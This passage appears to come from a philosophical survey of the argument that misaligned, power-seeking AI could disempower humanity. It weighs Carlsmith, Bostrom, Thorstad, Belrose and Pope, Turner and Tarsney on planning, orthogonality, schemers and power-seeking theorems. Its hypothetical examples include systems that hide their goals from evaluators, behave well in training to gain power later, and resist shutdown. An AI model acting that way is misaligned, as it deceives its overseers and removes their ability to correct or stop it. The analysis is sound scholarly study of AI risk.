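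A chatbot is harder to classify, because a system that only answers questions can still count as a planner if it plans how to produce its answers, for instance by choosing which lines of reasoning to pursue. Carlsmith thinks a large language model might do something like this internally, and that its output may not reveal whether it does.

The case is clearer for a coding agent, a language model that can read a program, change it, run tests and try again. Linch's example is Anthropic's Claude Code, which can carry out programming projects on its own. The easiest way to predict what such an agent will do after a failed test is to ask what would make the test pass, so by Carlsmith's standard it seems to be planning. The definition doesn't require objectives to be lasting or self-chosen, so it can cover an agent that gets its task from a person and may have no aims after finishing it. The agent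 is strategically aware only if it also uses a reasonably accurate picture of people and power in its planning, and a model may have that picture without using it to fix a program.

The definition does not refer to consciousness. A chess engine can beat a person whether or not it experiences anything. Bales and colleagues say that the argument does not assume consciousness, personhood or humanlike desires, because it depends on how well the systems perform at tasks that bring power. The argument does not require malice either, as in Linch's version, because a plan can harm people who are merely in its way. Consciousness might give an AI system moral claims of its own, but it is not a condition for planning.

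### Why people would build planners

Much valuable work does not seem to need a planner. Carlsmith mentions translating languages and classifying proteins, and he grants that APS systems may never be an important part of the economy. He still gives three reasons to expect them, and puts the most weight on their usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all require someone to choose steps by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. If a system cannot do this, a person has to. In Linch's military example, an army will often prefer a drone that can assess a battlefield and form its own plan to one that identifies targets superbly but waits for a slow human to direct each action.

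People can easily overstate how much planning a task requires. Carlsmith thinks they have a poor record when they infer that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. When he was writing, self-driving cars had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. He says he would be substantially comforted if systems that plan turned out to have no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

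Even where a task doesn't require planning, systems that plan may be easier to build with the available techniques. Carlsmith compares this to the market for tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, demand for tables gives carpenters an incentive to make flammable ones, even though nobody wants tables to be flammable. Many useful jobs have little training data, so the most efficient way to automate them may be to train a general planner that learns quickly and then adapt it to each job.

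Planning could also develop as a by-product of training. A system trained only to predict text might learn to make plans internally because planning helps it predict, and its developer might be unable to tell. This is the most speculative reason, and it depends on the first, since training will favour planning only where planning improves the results. It has also become less important, because people are building goal-pursuing systems deliberately. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, projects such as Auto-GPT connected it to the internet and tried to make it pursue goals, and companies now sell agents designed to do so.

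### The coherence argument

Some writers argue that sufficiently advanced systems will pursue goals whatever their builders intend. Their coherence argument, which goes back to Omohundro, starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. A trader can exchange the system's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for the original apple, collecting a penny each time. The system then has the same apple and three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the process.

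Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the general argument. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. For an action *a*, expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*),

summed over the possible states of the world *s*. Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U(*s*, *a*) is the value it gives to the outcome of *a* in that state. According to the argument, an agent that violates any of the axioms will accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Advanced systems will not have so costly a weakness, so they will behave as expected utility maximisers.

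Bales rejects both steps. Nobody has shown that violating continuity, the axiom about trading off risks, guarantees a loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be strange, but each payment lowers the agent's risk of disaster.

He also doubts that advanced systems will avoid every exploitable pattern of preferences. A company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even though each member is consistent, and competition has not driven such companies out of business. To exploit a system's preferences, a swindler would have to know them and control the goods in question, and lying would usually be easier. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort and computing power that developers could use to improve other abilities. Bales adds that knowing a system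 maximises expected utility does not by itself let us predict what it will do, because any behaviour fits some choice of beliefs and utilities.

Bales allows the weaker conclusion that development will push advanced systems towards consistency, especially in situations they often meet and where others might exploit them. Even this pressure may not make them fully consistent, since, as Grace points out, a system that tries to repair a circle of preferences may change one of them and leave the circle intact. If the coherence argument fails, the premise is only slightly weaker, because Carlsmith's planners do not have to maximise anything and their usefulness is a separate reason to expect them. The failure would matter more for the claim that advanced systems must pursue a single goal without limit.

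### Whether people could choose something safer

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes an alternative to general agents, a broad range of AI services that each perform a limited task. For example, one service might design a drug and another check it for side effects. Bales and colleagues summarise his view as saying that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is possible and desirable. If such services could do everything people wanted at a similar cost, there would be little incentive to build general agents.

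Carlsmith replies that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unbounded aims, which the premise does not assume. He also argues that narrow services can together form a system that plans. To automate a chief executive's work, a company might use one system to generate plans, a second to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide it into tasks. The combination would plan in pursuit of earnings, although none of the four systems has that goal on its own.

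The modular design still has an advantage, because people can perform some of the steps themselves, including approval. But Carlsmith thinks that as the systems get faster, these people may slow everything down and companies may face pressure to remove them. Drexler's proposal is a good reason to think safer designs exist, but a much weaker reason to expect everyone to keep using them.

Governments could instead ban the most capable systems. Cappelen and colleagues discuss several versions, from a limit just above present systems, which would be hard to define, to a ban on machine learning altogether. Enforcement would be helped by the fact that large models need specialised chips, which are scarce and hard to make. But states would have to agree that the danger was real, and each would have an incentive to continue while the others stopped. Bales and colleagues expect attempts to prevent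 development to be local and temporary unless some global body can enforce them. That seems a reasonable guess about present politics, though a serious accident could change the politics. The possibility of a ban is an awkward objection to the affirmative case, because governments would be most likely to impose one if they had come to accept that case.

Grace's doubt about how much goal-directedness the market will demand depends on treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A thermostat is near one end of the range, and an improved thermostat might also control the windows. A system near the other end would take any worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including funding research and building a mining empire. What she calls weak pseudo-agents fall in between. They make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to achieve it. For example,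 a household robot might keep a house tidy using a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". Those rules would not lead it to look for a better method or to become more consistent.

Grace suspects that demand will stop well short of the mining empire. Customers dislike unpleasant surprises, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she expects the market to favour more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm will fall on other people.

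She is probably right that few customers want the extreme, but the premise requires demand only for systems that do more than follow fixed rules. A task that takes a skilled person several days rarely goes as expected, and a system that cannot find another way when its first attempt fails will not finish it. Customers who want long tasks done therefore have a reason to pay for planning in Carlsmith's sense. They have much less reason to pay for a system that considers every possible means, so the demand for planners is weak evidence that the resulting systems would try to gain power over people.

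## The premise that their goals will differ from what people want

Even an extremely capable planner is no threat to people if its goals match theirs, so the affirmative case needs a reason to expect a mismatch. A common example is a system whose only final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake) is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole world into paperclips, including people. The orthogonality thesis is an answer to many people's first reaction to this example, which is that anything clever enough to do this would be clever enough to see that it was wrong.

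### What the orthogonality thesis establishes

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Bostrom argues that a system could use that skill to pursue almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for complicated goals, and one that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

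Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, a system could learn every moral truth without being motivated to act morally. But the thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong. For instance, a strong enough desire for something else might override whatever motivation the moral beliefs produced.

All of this concerns what is possible. It refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, and goes no further. A surgeon could be a murderer, but this is no reason to suspect any particular surgeon. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often slide from the possibility of unfriendly AI to its likelihood, and that the name encourages them, since many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 respondents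 thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. (A second poll, worded differently, pointed the other way.)

Even if intelligence and goals were uncorrelated, bad goals might still be rare. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, mention chess computers, which differ greatly in ability but all have the same goal. Nobody worries that the next one will try to lose, because its builders choose its goal. Nearly all developers want AI whose goals are compatible with human life, and if such goals turn out to be about as easy to instil as any others, most systems will have them.

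### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis can support the conclusion that AI is an existential risk. They reconstruct the argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

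Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, which realises that it cannot win if somebody turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a system that can work this out could never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to suppose that its reasoning would stop short of that conclusion.

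Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to accept it. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether anything matters more than winning, but it would need a standard for deciding, and its only standard is the number of games won. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser considering whether to devote itself to ecosystems instead would judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its goal. It could also work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and do it anyway, because obeying them is not part of its goal.

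Häggström admits a way out, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these claims. Häggström doubts that all three hold, but he gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also concedes that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of any kind. Even an objective morality might not favour human survival. If pleasure were all that mattered, a superintelligence might have a duty to replace people with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

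Häggström seems right about the main point. Müller and Cannon give good reason to think that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but reflection changes people's goals largely by appealing to other things they already care about. A system that cared only about Go would have nothing else to appeal to. The systems in his examples each have one clear goal, though. If advanced systems are as inconsistent as Bales thinks they may be, they could have several vague goals, and reflection might change those for better or for worse. The exchange is also only about whether a superintelligence could keep a bad goal, and gives no reason to expect it to have one in the first place.

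### How a mismatch could arise

One reason is reward misspecification. Developers often train a system by giving its behaviour a score, called a reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They usually can't write down exactly what they want, so they score something easier to measure. Training then favours whatever raises the score, even if it doesn't produce what they wanted. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which stopped it from seeing any.

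Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. Thorstad's example is an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Because opening chests requires keys, an agent that aims partly at collecting keys can also do well. As long as this aim leads to much the same behaviour as aiming at opening chests, the two earn similar rewards, so training on the reward can't separate them. The agent came to pursue keys for their own sake, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

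Developers could fix either problem if they noticed it, but a system's goals are hard to check. They can watch how the system behaves, but the same behaviour can come from different goals. They can look inside it, but Thorstad notes that even current systems remain hard to interpret. A system that understands its situation may also have a reason to hide its goals. Similarly, if a bank inspects its tills every Friday, a thief who knows the schedule can make sure his till balances that day, so the inspection won't distinguish him from an honest cashier. Hidden goals make misalignment more likely to last until people are using the system, though no more likely to arise.

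### Counting the goals that fit

These examples show that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it will. According to the counting argument, it probably will, because a great many goals would lead a system to behave well in training and developers intend only a few of them. Carlsmith has used a version of the argument about "schemers", systems that behave well in training to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training would serve nearly all of them, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals to do equally well.

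In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) respond with a parody. Consider a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs (counting numbers with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000.

Training on 992 problems settles only 992 of the answers. The number of rules that fit the training problems perfectly is still

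19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

and nearly all of them give nonsense for other pairs. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should memorise its 992 answers and fail at everything else. In fact, networks trained in this way do learn to answer problems they have not seen. The argument also predicts that larger networks, which can represent more of the bad rules, should do worse on new problems, but wider networks usually do better.

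Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can learn bad rules, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Researchers deliberately rewarded failure on a separate set of examples, and this produced networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks were often quite similar to the ones that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training could have produced them, but it has a strong tendency not to.

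Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show what is wrong with the principle. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Picking a chord "at random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the picking is done, and the same is true of picking a goal at random from all possible goals.

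Carlsmith defended a looser version of his argument in a comment on Belrose and Pope's post. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn hardly anything about what he likes to eat. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that neural networks' success at addition may be weak evidence about which goals they will acquire.

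Others in the discussion wanted to correct the counting method. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said the post makes a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity, and several commenters explained how a better count would work. Training favours simple rules, and addition is much simpler than a rule that adds correctly 992 times and then gives arbitrary answers. A count that gives simple rules more weight therefore predicts that networks will learn to add. But it predicts that they will learn the intended goal only if that goal is simple compared with the other goals that fit the training data, and the simplest goal may well be one that nobody wants.

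One experiment can be used to argue for or against this premise. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to go for the coin. This suggests that a little varied data may rule out many wrong goals, since the agent could have learned some bizarre rule that fitted all the examples but did not. But the researchers knew which two goals the agent might be confusing, and developers of more complicated systems often won't know which goals to tell apart.

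The parody also fits schemers less well than it fits memorisers. A network that has memorised its answers fails on new problems, whereas a schemer would pass because it would behave well for as long as that served its purposes. Belrose and Pope have other reasons to doubt that schemers will appear. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Matthew Barnett, who agreed that the counting argument is weak, replied that nobody knows enough about future systems to be so confident, and that the way people train AI might reward scheming.

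The parody undercuts the counting argument in Pollock's sense, because it gives a reason to doubt that the argument supports its conclusion without giving a reason to think the conclusion is false. Which goals training favours is an empirical question that counting can't settle.

### How much misalignment the argument needs

As Thorstad points out, a system that slightly overvalued situations in which humans drink green tea would be misaligned, but it would not be worrying. If "misaligned" covers cases like this, people will almost certainly build misaligned systems, but nothing alarming follows. The affirmative case requires a mismatch large enough that a system would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get something else.

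Thorstad describes two ways in which a mismatch could be this large. In catastrophic underweighting, a system gives significantly less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than it should. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the disvalue of disempowerment. Let *D* be the disvalue that a system gives to disempowering humanity, and *V* the extra value, by its own standards, of what it could achieve by doing so. If it simply weighs the two and is sure to succeed, it prefers disempowerment when

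*V* > *D*.

Underweighting makes *D* too small, and swamping makes *V* too large. Suppose a system's *D* is a million. If every extra paperclip is worth 1, the system would disempower humanity for a million and one paperclips. But if the first extra paperclip is worth 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, all the paperclips in the universe are worth less than 2, and the system would leave people alone. A very odd goal can therefore be harmless if the system soon has enough of what it wants. With these diminishing values, the system would leave people alone even if *D* were only half a million, so even serious underweighting is not always enough to cause a catastrophe.

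Grace is hopeful that the mismatch will be small. She argues that people's values differ from one another's, so leaving the future to an AI system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other person. She also disputes the claim that human value is fragile, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger. He argued that leaving a single component out of human values, such as boredom, might result in a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Grace answers that a human face would also look terrible without a nose, but AI systems trained on pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. People forget components when they write a list from memory, whereas systems that learn from many examples tend to make smaller mistakes. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values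 it was trained on, since its real values could be almost anything.

Reward misspecification could produce a mismatch as large as the argument needs. Thorstad quotes Stuart Russell's story in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. The system gives no weight to anything its instructions leave out, so *D* is zero. But this requires the instruction to be the system's entire goal, and Thorstad argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand human instructions so crudely.

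The evidence from goal misgeneralisation is less clear. Thorstad says that no known example comes close to the degree that a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects fewer and smaller errors of this kind as systems become more capable and encounter more varied situations in training. He is right about the examples, but it is hard to see how the errors in them could have been more severe. A game of keys and chests has no people for the agent to disempower, so its behaviour there could not show how much weight it would give them. The examples are therefore weak evidence for or against a catastrophic mismatch.

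The counting argument would support the broadest conclusion if it worked, because most conceivable goals have nothing to do with human beings. It is also the least secure of the reasons to expect AI goals to differ from what people want. Experiments have clearly demonstrated smaller mismatches, but the case for a catastrophic one still depends mostly on hypothetical systems and on disputed claims about what training tends to produce.

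### Whether understanding morality helps

Wiener and Russell worried that people would have to state their purposes exactly, and would get them wrong. Language models have made this worry less pressing. Thorstad reports that Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that these models understand morality rather well, and so are much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Thorstad tried Russell's story on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all humans with tumours. It answered no, giving as its reason that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

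The obvious reply is that a system can understand a value without being moved by it. A successful con artist has to understand honesty, trust and gratitude very well, and Häggström's Go player knows which actions would violate the Ten Commandments. Thorstad's conversation shows that the model can recognise the right answer and give it when asked, but a system that cared only about appearing trustworthy would have given the same answer. The conversation therefore doesn't show what the model would do with real power over a real laboratory. A further difficulty is that models that learn by predicting human writing have to learn how both cruel and kind people reason, so later training has to determine which kind of reasoning guides their actions.

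Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. In some traditions, such as Kant's, anyone who really knows that an act is right has some motivation to do it. But even if this is true of people, a language model may be able to predict moral judgements accurately without having insight in Kant's sense, and its answers are evidence only of accurate prediction.

The reply is sound, but a system's understanding of what people mean is still somewhat reassuring. If a system already has an accurate idea of what people mean by "cure cancer", developers no longer have to spell it out, and training only has to get the system to act on that idea, which is probably easier than building it from nothing. This understanding also makes the tomato and cancer stories less typical of what is likely to go wrong. But it makes hidden misalignment harder to detect, because a system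 that knows exactly what its evaluators hope to see is better at deceiving them. On balance, this understanding should lower the probability of a catastrophic mismatch, though by how much depends on how systems behave when they act rather than talk, which experiments on recent models have begun to test.

### The weakest premise that is enough

According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, the two defend a very strong version of this premise, that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have fundamentally alien preferences. The reply objects that they support this with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. Even if the objection is correct, the affirmative case needs only a much weaker version of the premise.

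Carlsmith's third premise, which Thorstad labels Alignment Difficulty, can hold even if aligned systems are possible to build. It requires only that they be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to deploy. Similarly, two apartment blocks in an earthquake zone might look the same and be equally comfortable, though only one would survive a strong earthquake. Engineers know how to build the safe one, but it costs more and takes longer, and buyers can't see the difference. Unsafe blocks may then fill the city, even though nobody wants them and engineers could have built safe ones for everyone.

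For the comparison to matter, "misaligned" has to mean a mismatch as large as underweighting or swamping, and "aligned" has to allow minor mismatches such as liking green tea too much. The premise is then that it is much harder to build a capable planner that would reject human disempowerment in every situation it might meet than to build one that only seems to. Reward misspecification and the difficulty of checking goals both support this, because either can make what looks good differ from what is good, so the counting argument is not needed.

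The premise would be false if the training that makes a system useful also made it safe enough. Grace's comparison with faces and the moral understanding of language models both suggest that this could happen. If it did, a company would get a safe system at little or no extra cost and would have no reason to settle for a dangerous one. Because this is a serious possibility, "plausible", Carlsmith's word for this step, describes the premise better than "very likely".

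## The premise that such systems will seek power

A system with the wrong goals may never try to take control of anything. The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests did nothing to stop the researchers from retraining it. Carlsmith's fourth premise, that some misaligned systems will seek power, therefore needs a separate argument. The usual argument is that power is useful for almost any goal.

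### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Omohundro, who gave the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off. In 2008 Omohundro used the term "basic drives" for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word "drive" wrongly suggested an urge that the system feels. People file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with most of their plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

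Instrumental values are things worth having as means to something else. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that some of them are convergent, meaning that having them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" in most circumstances, whatever the agent's final goal. He concludes that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Later writers, including Carlsmith, group such things together as forms of power.

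Bostrom's argument for self-preservation begins with a system whose goal extends into the future. The system can often do more to achieve that goal if it is still running later, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. But he notes that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals continues. He adds that a system may even have a reason to change its goals. For example, it might come to value keeping promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

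*Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares power to fuel. Nearly all drivers have to stop for petrol, wherever they are going. The comparison explains why we might predict what a system will seek without knowing its final goals. But the affirmative case also needs systems that would seize control of resources, and the comparison doesn't support that, because drivers usually just buy the petrol they need.

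### Three claims about power

Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence often run together claims of very different strength. Applied to power, they are:

- **Goal Realization:** power would make a wide range of agents more likely to achieve their goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

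Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains the first two claims and infers the second from the first. Thorstad uses himself as an example of why this is too quick. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He does pursue money modestly, since he hopes to be paid every month. So Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit are both true of him, but nothing like Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is. He adds that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, regardless of their poor chances of managing it.

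The inference fails because Goal Realization describes what would help an agent achieve a goal, but the agent's behaviour depends on everything it cares about. Thorstad's other values rule out the robbery, no matter how useful the money would be.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also points out that power can be useful to a system without being worth seeking. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. He warns that the phrase "will be incentivised" obscures this distinction. It can mean that a system would benefit from having power or that trying to get power would be worthwhile overall, and we can predict the system's behaviour only from the second.

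Some people have replied to Gallow that gaining power would have smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the system wants. He is right about some drawbacks, such as harm to people, which counts as a drawback only if the system's values make it one. But delay and the risk of failure count against almost any plan, and a more capable system would usually face less of both. Greater ability therefore makes Gallow's reason for not becoming a billionaire less relevant to AI, but it doesn't weaken Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank.

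### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal result of having goals. The best-known theorem is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. A toy case shows how it works. Suppose a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. The probability that the system does better by staying on is therefore

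P(stay on) = 3/4.

If staying on leads to *n* possible outcomes, shutting down leads to one, and each is equally likely to be the one the system most prefers, the probability that it prefers to stay on is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is 99. The system would usually prefer to stay on because that makes more outcomes available, so the argument doesn't need to assume that it values survival.

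Turner and colleagues take a set of values and consider every way of assigning them to the outcomes, so they do not rely on a particular distribution. If the four values are 10, 3, 2 and 1, for example, there are 24 ways to assign them. Six of these give the 10 to shutdown, and the other 18 favour staying on.

Their full model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power that an agent has in state *s* as

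Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V\* is the total discounted reward the agent can get by acting optimally from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly an agent's average ability to achieve whatever goals it might have.

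Turner and colleagues compare two actions an agent could take. Suppose the possible futures after the first action include a copy of all those after the second, perhaps with the states relabelled, and no other action leads to either set of futures. They prove that at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among states favour the first action as favour the second. Their model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so nearly any alternative offers at least as many options.

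Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that we can learn much from it about real systems. The theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally for its reward function. More importantly, counting permutations helps predict a system's likely behaviour only if the system could easily have had any of the permuted goals, and training does not pick goals at random. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values the outcomes at 1 and −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, three quarters of the permutations would favour something other than helping, as in the toy case. But the extra options would not make him more dangerous, because his values came from his genes and upbringing, and he could not easily have had the opposite ones.

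The example assumes that training gives AI systems decent values about as reliably as upbringing gives them to people. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's third premise will dispute this. But the theorem can't settle the dispute, because its model does not include training.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how we describe shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing only harmless things such as counting sheep. If we replace shutdown in the toy case with a Dreamland that has five outcomes, the agent prefers to go there in five eighths of the draws. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, engineers could apparently make systems safe by offering them a big enough Dreamland. But a sophisticated system might see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, in which case counting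 states is a poor guide to its behaviour. As with Bertrand's chords, the probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

Even a system that resists shutdown may not want to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but do not prove it. Their definition of power also fits a system that wants to be in the best position to save the whales. Thorstad suggests that the theorem is more useful later in the argument, as a reply to people who think we could switch off a system that was already trying to disempower us.

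### Agents with random goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* by trying to defend what is right about instrumental convergence. He agrees that the existing theorems rely on rather specific assumptions about goals and environments, so he uses a more general framework.

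Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree, in which some forks are choices and others are chance events. Each path ends in a final outcome, and each strategy gives the agent a "lottery", a probability for each outcome. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but is sceptical of the argument that advanced systems must do so. The agent's goals are random in the sense that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values, no set of values is ruled out in advance, and it is not indifferent between all outcomes.

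A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose position A than position B if A offers every lottery that B offers and some others. If A widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will choose A with probability 1. Survival usually counts as a gain in power on these definitions, because an agent that stays alive can generally produce the same outcome as being dead by doing nothing. The agent may even accept some risk to reach a position that gives it more power.

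These results apply only when one position is better in this demanding sense, and most real choices open up some possibilities while closing off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of every kind of random agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Neither position offers a kind of power that both agents would prefer, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

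The problem largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for getting whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence best predicts the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of getting near-absolute power, unless they expect to do very well without it or seeking it has very serious downsides. If future AI systems live in a world with many powerful rivals, as people do now, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

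Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he says he is unsure how much weight to give the overall argument for catastrophe. He also notes that power is not always zero-sum. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's gain in power becomes another's loss when they want different things and neither will defer, which is the situation people worried about misaligned AI have in mind.

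Gallow also considers an agent with random desires, whom he calls Sia, and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This barely weakens the thesis, which is about agents improving their position now so that they can do more later. His results about sequences of choices are more relevant. In one game, Sia can take the prize on offer each day or wait for the next, and taking a prize ends the game. With ten prizes, the chance that she likes the first one best is 1 in 10, so she will probably wait. The game has the same structure as the toy case, with waiting in place of staying on.

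Gallow concludes that Sia will favour acts that leave more choices for later, acts that leave less to chance and, in many situations, acts that preserve her desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.) But he finds no general tendency to seek resources, technology or survival. To show that favouring later choices is different from favouring survival, he imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Since playing could lead to many more choices, an agent with random desires would probably play.

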